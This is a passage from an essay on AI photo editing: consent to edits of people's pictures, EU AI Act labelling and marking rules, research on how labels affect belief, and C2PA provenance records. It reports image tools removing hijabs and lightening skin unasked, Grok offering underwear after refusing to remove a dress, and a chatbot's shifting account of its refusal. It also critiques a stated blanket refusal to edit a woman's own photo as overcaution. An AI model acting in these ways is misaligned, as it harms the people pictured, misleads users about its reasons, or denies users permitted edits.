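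*AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, a 2026 letter in Dawn, describes a larger test that did use photographs. The researcher, whom the website Practice Source names as Moazzam of Berkeley Law, uploaded photos of women wearing hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two removed the hijab and invented hair in its place. The other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes keeping a distorted or partial covering. People often use headshot services on photos of themselves, so a woman may upload her own picture and still lose her hijab. She needs a tool that leaves religious dress alone unless somebody asks for a change, and a rule about when to refuse requests wouldn't give her that.

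### Does a public photo imply permission?

Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) launched the company's image model on 7 July 2026. One feature let users put the likeness of any adult with a public Instagram account into a new picture by tagging the account. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), account holders were included unless they opted out, and Meta didn't notify them when somebody used their likeness. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy.

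Meta removed the feature three days later. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the company said it had meant to offer a creative tool and let people decide whether others could use their public posts, but that the feature had "missed the mark".

Muse Image made new pictures and left the posted ones unchanged, but it still assumed that people who make a photo public have agreed to what others do with it. Any photo editor could be built on the same assumption. People who post publicly have agreed to some things, such as strangers looking, commenting and sharing the link. But the woman in Odoul's post was walking down a busy street. Anyone who does that accepts that strangers will see her, and nobody would conclude that they may change her clothes.

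The inference is also flawed because only the account holder could opt out, and they can't consent for everyone in their pictures. A public account includes pictures of friends, children and colleagues, some of whom keep their own accounts private or have none.

The default did badly against the conditions for an uploader's consent. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* pointed out that anyone who knew a username could use that person's face without asking or telling them. One setting covered every kind of picture, and opting out couldn't recall images that people had already downloaded. Meta also couldn't use the usual excuse that an editing tool can't tell whom a photo shows. Muse users had to name the account, so Meta knew whose likeness was involved and could have asked that person first. Instagram already lets people approve tags before they appear on their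 profiles.

Withdrawing the feature changed less than the headlines suggested. It removed the shortcut and the suggestion that everyone with a public account had already consented. But Muse Image accepts photos as input, so a user can presumably still save a public picture and upload it. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, notes that the underlying technology wasn't particularly novel.

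In January 2026 the presenter Maya Jama tried to refuse edits in advance. She told Grok on X that she did not authorise it to edit any photo of her, and asked it to deny such requests from third parties. LADbible's *Maya Jama calls out Elon Musk's Grok over 'scary' fake explicit images* reported that Grok replied, but a reply in one thread doesn't necessarily affect what the model does in somebody else's conversation. To honour refusals like hers, a service would need to keep a register of faces and check every upload against it. That could work for a few thousand people who badly want it, but the service would also have to scan everyone else's face, and a politician could join the register to avoid ridicule.

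### What standing the law gives

The GDPR protects anyone who is identifiable in a picture, whether or not they have an account with the service. It exempts people who edit a friend's photo purely for private use, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Lindqvist (2003) that publishing on the open internet falls outside that exemption. A hijab or a scar can reveal information about religion or health, which companies generally may not process without a special justification, such as the person having plainly made it public. Making information public is not the same as consenting to its use, so the company still needs a separate legal basis for whatever it does with the picture.

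France's criminal code goes further and forbids publishing a montage of someone's image without their consent, unless the montage is obvious or the publisher discloses it. Odoul posted the altered picture above another user's post containing the original, which might make the alteration obvious enough to be exempt. The rule is aimed at deception, so it probably wouldn't protect Piper much either.

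In California, people can sue over the use of their likeness in advertising, but only if a viewer could recognise them in the photo. An edit that changes a student's race and gender may make him unrecognisable, which would weaken his claim. The GDPR has a similar gap because it protects only identifiable people. A larger edit can therefore leave someone with less legal protection, when a person in Ramirez's position would want more.

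It is also unclear how far the maker of the tool is responsible. The British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, in a case about sexualised images. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as a test of an AI firm's liability for its outputs.

### When refusing is the wrong answer

Piper and Lilly make a good case from dignity, and Odoul's post adds misrepresentation and religious practice. Someone who saw only the altered picture would think the woman had gone out bareheaded. The edit is wrong because it shows a recognisable woman uncovered to people she chose to be covered in front of, whether or not the hair looks like hers. One might argue that no privacy was lost, since the hair is invented, as are the faces behind removed masks. But a fake nude also shows an invented body, and hardly anyone accepts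 that as an excuse.

Still, edits to pictures of other people can't always require consent. A satirist might answer Odoul by putting him in the headscarf and long dress that his post had removed. He would surely refuse permission, and satire would lose much of its value if it needed the target's permission. Odoul could claim that his own post was political expression too, but the satire would target a politician for something he did in public, while his post targeted a woman who had only crossed a road.

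Other legitimate requests look much like the ones in the tests. A costume designer may have a still of an actor in a nun's habit and want to see her in a 1950s suit. The habit is a costume, so removing it doesn't disrespect anyone's religious practice. A surgeon previewing an operation, as in Ilyosbekov's jaw and nose test, uploads a photo of a consenting patient's face and asks the tool to reshape it. A woman who stopped wearing a hijab years ago may want a family photo to show her as she is now.

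Some people want to edit their own scars. The charity Changing Faces estimates that about five million people in the United Kingdom have a visible difference, according to Tech Times UK. If a tool retouches one user's spot without comment but lectures another about identity when she mentions her scar, it treats her worse because of the scar. This is paternalism toward the people the refusal is meant to protect. Lilly complained that strangers had decided which version of her face was the good one, and a company that forbids her to edit it would also be making a decision about her face.

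This counts against Claude's stated position, in Young, that if it could edit images it would not remove a real woman's hijab, whatever the requester's intent. Taken literally, this means Claude would refuse even if the woman herself asked. The policy can't be bypassed with a false story, and a user who is wrongly refused can use another tool. But a malicious user can too, so the availability of other tools reduces both the harm of wrongly refusing and the benefit of refusing.

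An editing tool can often do better than a blanket rule by considering how the request is worded. "Soften the scar on my chin" names a change and suggests whose face it is. "Make her normal" does neither, so the tool would have to decide what is wrong with her. Asking the user what to change would take a few seconds and is easier to defend than refusing all such edits or carrying them all out. The question might stop some people who thought they were being kind, but not a determined bully, who could name the scar.

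### Is exposed skin the right line?

ChatGPT and Grok both refused to go as far as removing the dress. ChatGPT's explanation was that this would reveal the woman's body, whereas removing a hijab only changes what she has on her head. When the Guardian pressed it, ChatGPT accepted that exposing a woman's hair "can be a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice". A chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence of what caused the refusal, especially if the explanation changes under questioning. But many people would give the same explanation, so it deserves an answer.

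Nudity is a good place to draw the line for edits that a tool should refuse whatever the user's explanation. A company can check for it in the finished picture without knowing who the person is or what she believes. Fake nudes do severe harm, and there are few good reasons to undress a stranger in a photo, whereas people remove hats from pictures for many harmless reasons.

It works less well in practice than it sounds. Grok refused to remove the dress of the woman in the Guardian's portrait, but then offered to change it to underwear. In January, X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, but these may not have applied because the woman wasn't real.

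The bigger problem is using the same line to decide which edits are harmless, because how much of the body counts as exposed depends on the person. A woman who covers her hair in front of strangers is exposed by a picture of her bare head, even if it shows far less skin than most swimwear does. Welsh Women's Aid's *Generative AI in a Post-Truth Era* says that AI tools seem not to account for cultural differences in what counts as a sexualised image, and warns that survivors of so-called honour-based abuse are particularly vulnerable. For a woman whose relatives punish perceived immodesty, a convincing picture of her without a headscarf could be dangerous. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank, told the Guardian that removing a hijab may not clearly break platform rules but is "still harmful".

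A rule about skin also doesn't cover edits that add clothing or, as in Piper's case, don't involve clothing. Somebody could put a headscarf on a politician to start a rumour about her religion, and the picture would show less skin than the original.

A tool that refuses all requests for nudity can therefore still need a second, more flexible test for religious dress, scars and other features people recognize someone by. The reasonable default is to make the change when the request suggests that the person shown wants it, and to ask or decline when it suggests someone else does. Satire of public figures needs an exception, but it is hard to write one that Odoul couldn't have used. The default will sometimes be wrong because the tool has to infer permission. A user who is wrongly refused can explain and try again, but the person shown may not learn of a wrongly allowed edit until people are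 commenting on it online.

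## When viewers should be told about an edit

Viewers can't accept or refuse an edit, and they rarely have the original to compare, so the most anyone can do is tell them about it. Telling them about every edit would be useless because phones merge frames and estimate colours in nearly every picture, so someone has to decide which edits are worth mentioning.

### Which edits are material

An edit is material if it would change what a reasonable viewer believes about the people, things or events shown, or what that viewer does as a result. EU consumer law similarly forbids misleading adverts that are likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as renting a flat.

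Two other tests are easier to apply: whether generative AI made the edit, and what share of the pixels changed. The table compares all three on invented edits to a 12-megapixel photo.

| Edit | Generative AI? | Pixels changed | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening a picture of a birthday party | No | About 100% | No |
| Removing a speck of dust from the sky with generative fill | Yes | Under 0.01% | No |
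| Cloning over a damp patch in an advert for a flat | No | 1% | Yes |
| Turning the phone in a man's hand into a gun | Yes | 0.1% | Yes |

The tool test flags the dust edit but misses the damp patch edit, and the pixel test ranks the brightened party photo far above the gun edit. Software can still run both tests without any information about the viewers, whereas materiality depends on where the picture appears. Smoothed skin matters in an advert for face cream but hardly at all in a wedding album, even if the pixels are identical.

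Materiality has other weaknesses as a test for disclosure. The person judging the edit is often the one who made it, and a landlord who removes a damp patch from a photo will probably think the change is trivial. No one can foresee every later use of a picture, either. A photo taken in a restaurant may later be used as evidence in a dispute about who was there.

A partial answer is to treat marking and labels differently. A marking is machine-readable and doesn't take up the viewer's attention, so tools can mark edits generously and anyone with a reason to check can do so. Labels draw attention away from the picture, and people will stop reading them if most are about minor edits such as dust removal, so it makes sense to label only material edits.

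### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, to mark the system's output so that software can detect that AI generated or altered it. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, to label deepfakes visibly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets both duties. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

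"Deepfake" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers any image, audio or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This applies even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. One example in the guidelines is an AI-generated advertising image that makes a product look better than it is. If the landlord used AI to remove the damp patch, the advert would probably be a deepfake.

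Some edits are too minor to need disclosure. The guidelines mention removing a passer-by from the background, correcting colour and making cosmetic adjustments, but add that context matters. Substantially changing the background of a news photo may affect whether people can trust it, while a new background in a car advert usually won't. This is close to a materiality test, under which disclosure depends on whether the edit would affect how viewers judge the image.

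The guidelines differ from ordinary consumer law on who counts as a viewer. Greenberg Traurig noticed this in the May draft, and the final version kept it. Deployers must consider the whole audience they can reasonably foresee, including children and people who know little about AI, and misleading only those groups may be enough to require disclosure. Deployers don't have to consider strangers who might later see the picture through someone else's repost. A reasonable viewer is likewise best understood as someone the publisher could expect to see the picture.

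The labelling duty has large gaps. It doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, even if the person posts the result on social media. A private individual who asked Grok to "fix" Katie Piper's face would not have to label the picture, though Grok's provider would have to mark it. A politician who edited a photo with AI for a political post would probably count as professional, but one who only shared somebody else's edit would not be a deployer at all. Julien Odoul's duty would therefore depend on whether he edited the picture himself. The duty is lighter for work that is evidently satirical, where the deployer can disclose the edit in a way that doesn't spoil the joke.

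### Where the Commission draws the line on marking

Points 89 to 92 of the guidelines deal with edits that don't need marking. One exception covers standard editing, which prepares existing content for publication without generating anything new. Another covers edits that don't substantially alter the material or its meaning, and a third covers law enforcement. The lists of examples changed a good deal after the European Commission (2026) published a draft for consultation in May.

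| Edit | May draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing noise | Exempt | Exempt if the meaning and substance stay the same |
| Sharpening | Exempt if limited | Exempt if done for clarity |
| Filling in pixels for clarity or a new aspect ratio | Not listed | Exempt |
| Colourising a black-and-white picture | Needs marking | Exempt |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Needs marking | Exempt |
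| Blurring faces | Needs marking | Exempt |
| Adding or removing objects | Needs marking | Needs marking if it changes the meaning and substance |
| Replacing or substantially modifying a face | Not listed | Needs marking |
| Changing body shape or skin colour | Needs marking | Needs marking |

The change on face blurring is sensible. Viewers can see a blur for themselves, and it usually protects somebody.

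Colourisation is harder to justify. A black-and-white negative doesn't record whether a dress was green or red, so the model has to guess, as an upscaler does. That fits badly with the Commission's statement that standard editing generates no new content. Viewers of a family portrait may not care about the dress, but in a picture of a street battle the colour of an armband can show which side a man was on. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so a regulator could still decide that such an edit changes the meaning, which a company that reads only the list of examples won't expect.

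AP forbids its photographers to blur backgrounds or remove red-eye, but the European Commission exempts both edits from marking. A picture that needs no marking under EU law can therefore still be unacceptable to a news agency.

Point 92 matters most for general-purpose editors. If one tool can both straighten a horizon and replace a head, its provider is required to mark only the substantial changes, so it must either check whether each edit is substantial or mark every output. A cautious company will probably mark them all, which is legally safe but makes each marking less informative.

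### Smoothed skin, scars, lightening and upscaled faces

Light skin smoothing falls under the exemption for cosmetic edits that aren't substantive. A filter that also narrows the jaw would count as a substantial facial modification if the change is noticeable. Removing every freckle is somewhere between the two, and the guidelines don't define the boundary, but an edit that the person's friends would notice is probably worth marking. Whether it also needs a label depends on its use. In an advert for face cream, smooth skin is the advertised result, so viewers should know that software produced it.

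The guidelines don't mention scars. Removing a faint scar looks like a cosmetic edit, while removing the extensive scarring on Piper's face is clearly a substantial facial modification. But the size of an edit isn't a reliable guide to whether viewers should be told about it. If a man posts a photo to show that a police officer hit him, a small cut above his eye is the most important thing in it. An editing tool doesn't have access to the claim that will accompany the photo, so it should mark the removal and let whoever publishes the photo decide whether to label it.

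Changes to skin colour must be marked, whether or not anyone meant to make them, but brightening a photo is exempt even though it also lightens everyone's skin. A workable test is to compare the skin with the rest of the picture. If only the face gets paler while the walls and shirts stay the same, the edit has changed the person's skin colour.

A provider that marks a picture only when the user mentions skin will miss the kind of unrequested lightening that Seo and colleagues found. Marking every picture in which the model redrew a face would catch it. But viewers would learn only that AI had altered the picture, and the person in it would still have the wrong skin colour, so disclosure doesn't replace fixing the editing tool.

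The examples conflict on upscaled faces. Rescaling, sharpening and filling in pixels for clarity are all exempt, but a face that a model has built from a 16-pixel smudge is mostly new content and may not match any real person. Enlarging a sharp portrait to twice its size can reasonably count as standard editing. When the original is too blurred for people who know the person to recognise them, the output should carry a marking, and also a label if anyone publishes it as evidence of who was there. The guidelines give some support for this view in their comments on films, which treat routine post-production as harmless but an inauthentic depiction of people in a documentary as likely to mislead.

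### Platforms that show edits and platforms that make them

A platform that only distributes other people's pictures is neither a provider nor a deployer under the guidelines. The Commission strongly encourages such platforms to preserve markings and labels, but the AI Act doesn't require it. The very largest platforms have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The measures listed in that law include prominently marking deceptive images, whatever tool made them, so it could cover a fake made with a clone stamp, which the AI Act doesn't cover.

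The guidelines cover platforms that edit uploads themselves in much less detail. They exclude actors that only pass content on, but these platforms do more than that. A platform that runs its own AI enhancement on users' videos seems to be a provider, because it puts the system into service under its own name, and it is probably a deployer too.

If YouTube only denoised and sharpened Shorts, as it said, the marking exemption would cover the result. Creators could still object that they hadn't consented, as described earlier, but Article 50 would give European viewers no right to know about the processing. The exemption is less likely to cover a dating app that adds teeth to a closed-mouth smile, because that could well be a substantial facial modification, and people use the picture to decide whether to meet someone. The app would then need to do more than notify the photo's owner. It would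 have to mark the file, and probably label the photo for everyone who sees the profile.

### The Code of Practice and the December deadline

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns Article 50 into measures that companies can voluntarily sign up to. Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply, while others have to explain their own methods and can expect more questions from regulators. Providers who sign generally agree to mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

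According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the first draft of the Code would have required deployers to classify content as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted. The final Code, published on 10 June, dropped that requirement. It offers separate icons for generated and modified content, and a basic icon to which deployers can add details, but deployers may use their own equivalent label instead. This change spares publishers many arguments about borderline cases, but viewers may not learn whether AI generated the whole scene or altered one part of it.

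By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 had signed the section for deployers. The providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX editors. Adobe, Apple, Samsung, Canva, ByteDance and xAI aren't on the list, although together they supply many of the cameras, apps and chatbots that people use to alter photos. They must still comply with the Act if they offer these systems in the EU.

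Labelling duties and marking duties for new systems began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before that date until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. That grace period has ended, as Jarovsky (2026) reported on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Providers that still don't mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

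Nobody has to go back and mark pictures that AI altered before August, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. For some time, then, viewers will learn very little from the absence of a marking.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024, Meta began automatically labeling pictures "Made with AI" if their metadata indicated AI use. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photos. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on one of his basketball pictures and suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had caused it. PetaPixel reported that removing a speck with Photoshop's generative fill could trigger the label, while removing the same speck with an older tool did not.

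In July 2024 Meta changed its label's wording to "AI info", conceding that the old label hadn't always matched people's expectations. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content only edited with AI, but kept it visible on AI-generated content.

The first change removed a false statement, since Souza's picture came from a camera. The second was cruder because it treats all AI edits alike, so a photo of a politician with a weapon added can get the same hidden notice as a photo with dust removed. Meta reserved the right to add a more prominent label where altered media posed a high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter. That is the right test, but it only helps if someone at Meta notices the picture.

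If a business posted an AI-edited deepfake, the menu notice alone wouldn't satisfy Article 50. Under the Commission's guidelines, information hidden under layers of menus isn't clear and distinguishable. A business can rely on a platform's labelling tool only if the tool displays the notice properly.

### What labels do to belief

Most of the larger experiments have used wholly generated content, so they are an imperfect guide to edited photos. They do show that labels affect people, though not always as intended.

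*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 911 people to see social media posts with one of ten label designs or no label. The labels made people more likely to think that AI had generated or edited the content, but had no significant effect on whether they would like, comment on or share it.

*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Some labels described how the content was made, and others warned that it might mislead. All the labels reduced belief in the post's claim, but those that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

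A label that makes people doubt a claim helps only if the claim is false. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labelling an AI-generated image made participants less likely to believe the claim that came with it, whether the claim was true or false. A label on a news photo with an immaterial AI edit could likewise make readers doubt a true story, leaving them less well informed than if they had seen no label.

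Altay and Gilardi (2024) offer a likely reason in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. They tested text headlines, not pictures, on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label lowered accuracy ratings for both true and false headlines, mainly because people assumed that AI had written the whole thing. Souza's followers could easily have assumed that AI had made his whole photo.

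A label should therefore at least distinguish editing from generation. The Commission's user tests in several member states give this some support. Freshfields reports that icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice, and CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* also reports that adding text to the basic icon improved recognition. The tests measured whether people noticed and understood the icon, but not whether they then judged the picture correctly.

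AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, goes further and argues that labels should show how much AI was involved and give relevant context. For an edited photo, the most useful context is usually what changed. Viewers who read "AI replaced the background" can still trust the face, but with only "AI info" they have to guess what was edited, and the studies suggest that many will guess badly.

A clear warning may not stop a fake video from influencing viewers. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Some saw an explicit warning first. Across three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, most people still relied on the video when judging guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. Confessions are unusually powerful,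 and the researchers couldn't rule out every other explanation. Still, a publisher can't make a seriously misleading edit acceptable just by labelling it.

### Do unlabelled pictures gain undue credibility?

Labeling some altered pictures may lead viewers to treat unlabeled ones as genuine. AlgoSoc warned in its submission on the Code that people might take a missing label as a sign that a human made the content.

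The best-known evidence comes from fact-checking labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked people which headlines they would share. Without labels, people would have shared 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. When the researchers labelled some of the false headlines as false, people would have shared 16.1 per cent of those and 36.2 per cent of the unlabelled false ones.

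By these figures, a label reduces sharing by 13.7 points, while its absence increases sharing by 6.4 points. If the effects stayed the same size however many items were labelled, labels would have to reach about 32 per cent of false items to reduce sharing overall, since 6.4 ÷ (13.7 + 6.4) is 0.32. The effects would probably change, though, because people have less reason to trust unlabelled items when labels are rare.

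Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect with AI labels. False claims accompanied by human-made images became more credible when other images carried labels. This is a particular problem for edited photos because many misleading edits can legally go unlabeled. In the EU, these include edits made with non-AI tools, by private individuals, or before August. The landlord who uses a clone stamp may even benefit when his more honest competitors' photos are labeled.

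Pennycook and colleagues also tried labelling true headlines as true, which removed the problem in their experiment. The equivalent for photos would be a record of what has been done to a picture since it was taken. Where no such record is available, platforms can at least explain that a picture without a label may still have been edited, although few people will read the explanation.

### Retouching labels and body image

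France and Norway required labels on some retouched pictures before generative editing became common. Since October 2017, French advertisers have had to put "Photographie retouchée" on commercial photos in which they digitally made a model's figure thinner or fuller. The fine is €37,500 and can rise to 30 per cent of what the advertiser spent. The rule does not cover retouching of skin or hair. A 2023 law on influencers extended labelling to their commercial content and to changes to the face.

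Norway's broader rule took effect in July 2022. It requires advertisers and influencers to use a standard label if they have altered a person's body shape, body size or skin. Both countries' rules apply whatever software made the change, so they cover conventional retouching that Article 50 does not.

The laws aim to protect people from comparing themselves with impossible bodies, but experiments give little reason to think that labels do this. *Disclaimer labels on fashion magazine advertisements* (Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments, in which 120 and 114 female students saw fashion adverts with no label, a general warning or a specific warning that described the retouching. The type of label made no significant difference overall, but women who tended to compare their appearance with other people's became more dissatisfied with their bodies after seeing the specific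 warnings.

In *Social media is not real life* (2018), Fardouly and Holland tested disclaimers on Instagram pictures with 164 women aged 18 to 25. The disclaimers didn't improve how the women felt about their bodies, but did give them a worse impression of the woman in the pictures. *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers, 2020) reviewed the research and found little evidence that labels protect viewers' body image.

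Knowing that a body is unreal apparently doesn't stop people from wanting one like it. A specific label such as "AI slimmed the thighs" may also draw attention to the retouched area, and can invite the comparison it was supposed to prevent. A general label such as "body retouched" is therefore probably better in adverts. Specific labels are still useful for edits such as a replaced background, where they correct a belief about a place.

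The laws may work better as a deterrent. When the French rule took effect, Getty Images stopped accepting creative photos, which it sells for uses such as advertising, if the models' bodies had been retouched to look thinner or larger. It still accepted retouched skin and changed hair colour, which the French rule didn't cover. If companies don't want the label on their pictures, it can reduce retouching even if it doesn't help the people who read it. But the label doesn't discourage companies from hiring very thin models, whose photos need no retouching. France tries to deal with that separately by requiring models to have a medical certificate.

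### Edited images and memory

People also look at edited pictures of events they saw for themselves. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects memory in *Synthetic Human Memories*. They showed 200 people a set of original images, gave them an unrelated task, and then split them into four groups of 50. One group saw the originals again. The other three saw AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos based on the originals, or AI-generated videos based on the edited versions. All four groups then answered questions about the original images.

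People who saw edited versions reported more false memories. The effect was largest for videos made from edited images. People who watched these reported 2.05 times as many false memories as people who saw the originals, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. The groups were small, and the participants were remembering pictures that a researcher had just shown them. Memories of a real holiday have much more to support them, but they can also fade over the years.

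Labels may not stop a doctored photo from influencing what people believe. In *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs* (2018), Nash showed some people a photo of the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London, doctored to add protesters and unrest. The photo had a small effect on some of their beliefs about the event, and a version with a written disclaimer had a comparable effect.

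A false claim may mislead people as much in writing as in pictures. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 people about film remakes that never existed, such as a version of The Matrix starring Will Smith. On average, 49 per cent falsely remembered each remake, and deepfake clips were no more effective than written descriptions at producing these false memories.

Unlike a single false suggestion, edited family photos are viewed again and again, often long after people have forgotten the edit. Someone who removes an ex-partner from a wedding picture knows what she did, but her children may not. They could learn about the edit from a marking in the file, if they thought to check. Keeping the original next to the edited copy would be better, because it would show them who was there.

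## How the C2PA provenance standard records edits

A marking can show that AI altered a picture, but not what happened to it before or after. To learn that, viewers need the picture's provenance, the recorded history of where the file came from and what was done to it. The main standard for recording provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in February 2021, according to C2PA's news page. Apps show these records to users as Content Credentials.

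C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) sets out the technical rules. Version 2.3 is dated 5 January 2026, and version 2.4 was out by July. Version 2.4 keeps the same basic structure and adds an optional statement about which AI model a tool used and how closely a person supervised it.

### What a record contains

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a town councillor opening a playground, using a camera that supports the standard. The camera builds the record in four steps:

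1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model and the fact that the camera captured the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, usually a 256-bit number, and stores it in another assertion. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. C2PA calls this link the hard binding. The calculation skips the part of the file that holds the record, since a record can't contain a hash of itself.
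3. It lists the assertions in a claim, together with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest.

A validator, the software that checks a record, works through these steps in reverse. If someone repaints part of the picture, the file no longer matches its hash. If they also replace the hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim to match, the signature fails. They can still delete the record, or write a new one and sign it with their own key.

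So a viewer can learn little from a valid signature without knowing whose key made it. C2PA keeps a list of authorities that issue certificates to approved hardware and software, and validators distinguish records that are only valid from those whose signer's certificate traces back to this list. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, the list has been meant for products, not people. The signature on the playground photo therefore authenticates the camera but doesn't name the photographer, though a separate extension lets photographers and newsrooms add their names. C2PA's programme for checking that products follow the rules began in June 2025.

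When an editing program saves a changed version of the photo, the camera's hash no longer matches the image. The program writes a new manifest and lists the earlier version as an ingredient. An ingredient can be the parent of the new file, a component placed into it, or an input to a model, such as a prompt. A validator can compare only the newest manifest with the pixels, because the file doesn't normally contain the earlier versions of the image. Each program therefore checks the previous version when opening it and stores the result, and everyone later in the chain relies on that check.

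### One photo, four signers

Suppose the newspaper's picture editor crops the photo, an AI tool removes a litter bin from the background, and a social media platform shrinks and smooths the picture. The table shows a reasonable entry for each step. The action names come from the list in version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, and version 2.3 added to that list. The source types come from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

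| Step | Actions | Digital source type | What the entry must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera takes the photo | c2pa.created | digitalCapture, or computationalCapture if the camera merged several frames | Action name and source type |
| The editor crops it | c2pa.opened, c2pa.cropped | Optional; humanEdits fits | Action names and a link to the parent |
| The AI tool removes the bin | c2pa.opened, c2pa.edited | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | The same, plus a source type for the AI edit |
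| The platform shrinks and smooths it | c2pa.opened, c2pa.resized, c2pa.enhanced | algorithmicallyEnhanced, or the AI tool's value if the smoothing is generative | Action names and a link to the parent |

Each of these manifests also needs exactly one hard binding. The code that Google (2026) published for version 2.4 marks only the action's name as required in each entry. For AI edits, C2PA's non-binding white paper *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) also recommends recording the source type, the time and the software used.

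A full entry for the missing bin might look like this, in simplified form:

```
action:             c2pa.edited
digitalSourceType:  compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
when:               2026-12-01, 10:15 UTC
softwareAgent:      name and version of the AI tool
changes:            rectangle at x = 3600, y = 1800,
                    450 wide, 600 high (pixels)
description:        litter bin removed from background
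```

Despite its name, the c2pa.removed action doesn't cover erasing a bin that was there when the camera took the picture. It means taking out a component that someone had earlier placed in the file, such as a logo.

The changes field is the most useful part for viewers, because an app can use it to outline the altered area. It is recommended but optional, since some tools can't identify exactly which pixels they altered. Coordinates given in pixels can become wrong when the image is resized. If the cropped photo is 4,500 by 3,000 pixels and the platform shrinks it to 1,500 by 1,000, a rectangle that starts 3,600 pixels from the left lies outside the picture. C2PA therefore recommends percentages for files that somebody may later resize. Here the rectangle would start 80 per cent of the way across and 60 per cent of the way down at any size. A later crop would make the percentages wrong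 too, so the app would have to adjust for it.

### What viewers see at the end

*Where are you from* (Paquin, 2025) compares Content Credentials to a clothing label, which people can remove, leave out or fake. The last company to handle the playground photo largely determines what viewers can learn about it.

| What the platform does | Result of the check | What viewers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Signs both changes | Valid | The whole history, from capture to smoothing |
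| Signs the resizing but omits the smoothing | Valid | Everything except the smoothing |
| Leaves the AI tool's record on the changed file | Fails, because the hash doesn't match | That something changed after the last signature |
| Strips the record | Nothing to check | Nothing |

The second row is the most worrying, because the check succeeds and the history looks complete. The allActionsIncluded field is meant to help. If the platform sets it to true, it states that it did nothing beyond the listed actions. If the platform sets it to false, readers may assume there were others. Version 2.3 recommends filling in the field, and Google's code treats it as necessary for conforming to version 2.4. A cautious company can still set it to false on every file, which is honest but gives viewers almost no information.

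Under C2PA's rules, if a manifest lists only publishing, transcoding (which includes scaling to a new resolution) or repackaging, the signer is asserting that it made no editorial changes. A platform that resizes a photo or video and smooths a face in it, but records only transcoding, is therefore making a false statement if smoothing a face counts as an editorial change.

In the third row, a picture that a platform only shrank fails the same check as a forged one. Platforms that don't want to sign their own changes have an incentive to strip the record, because that avoids the error message.

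A photo stripped of its provenance record looks the same as one that never had a record. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, but adds that nobody should assume anything about a picture purely because the record is missing. That is the only sensible advice as long as most genuine photos have no record.

### Can the vocabulary separate denoising from a changed face?

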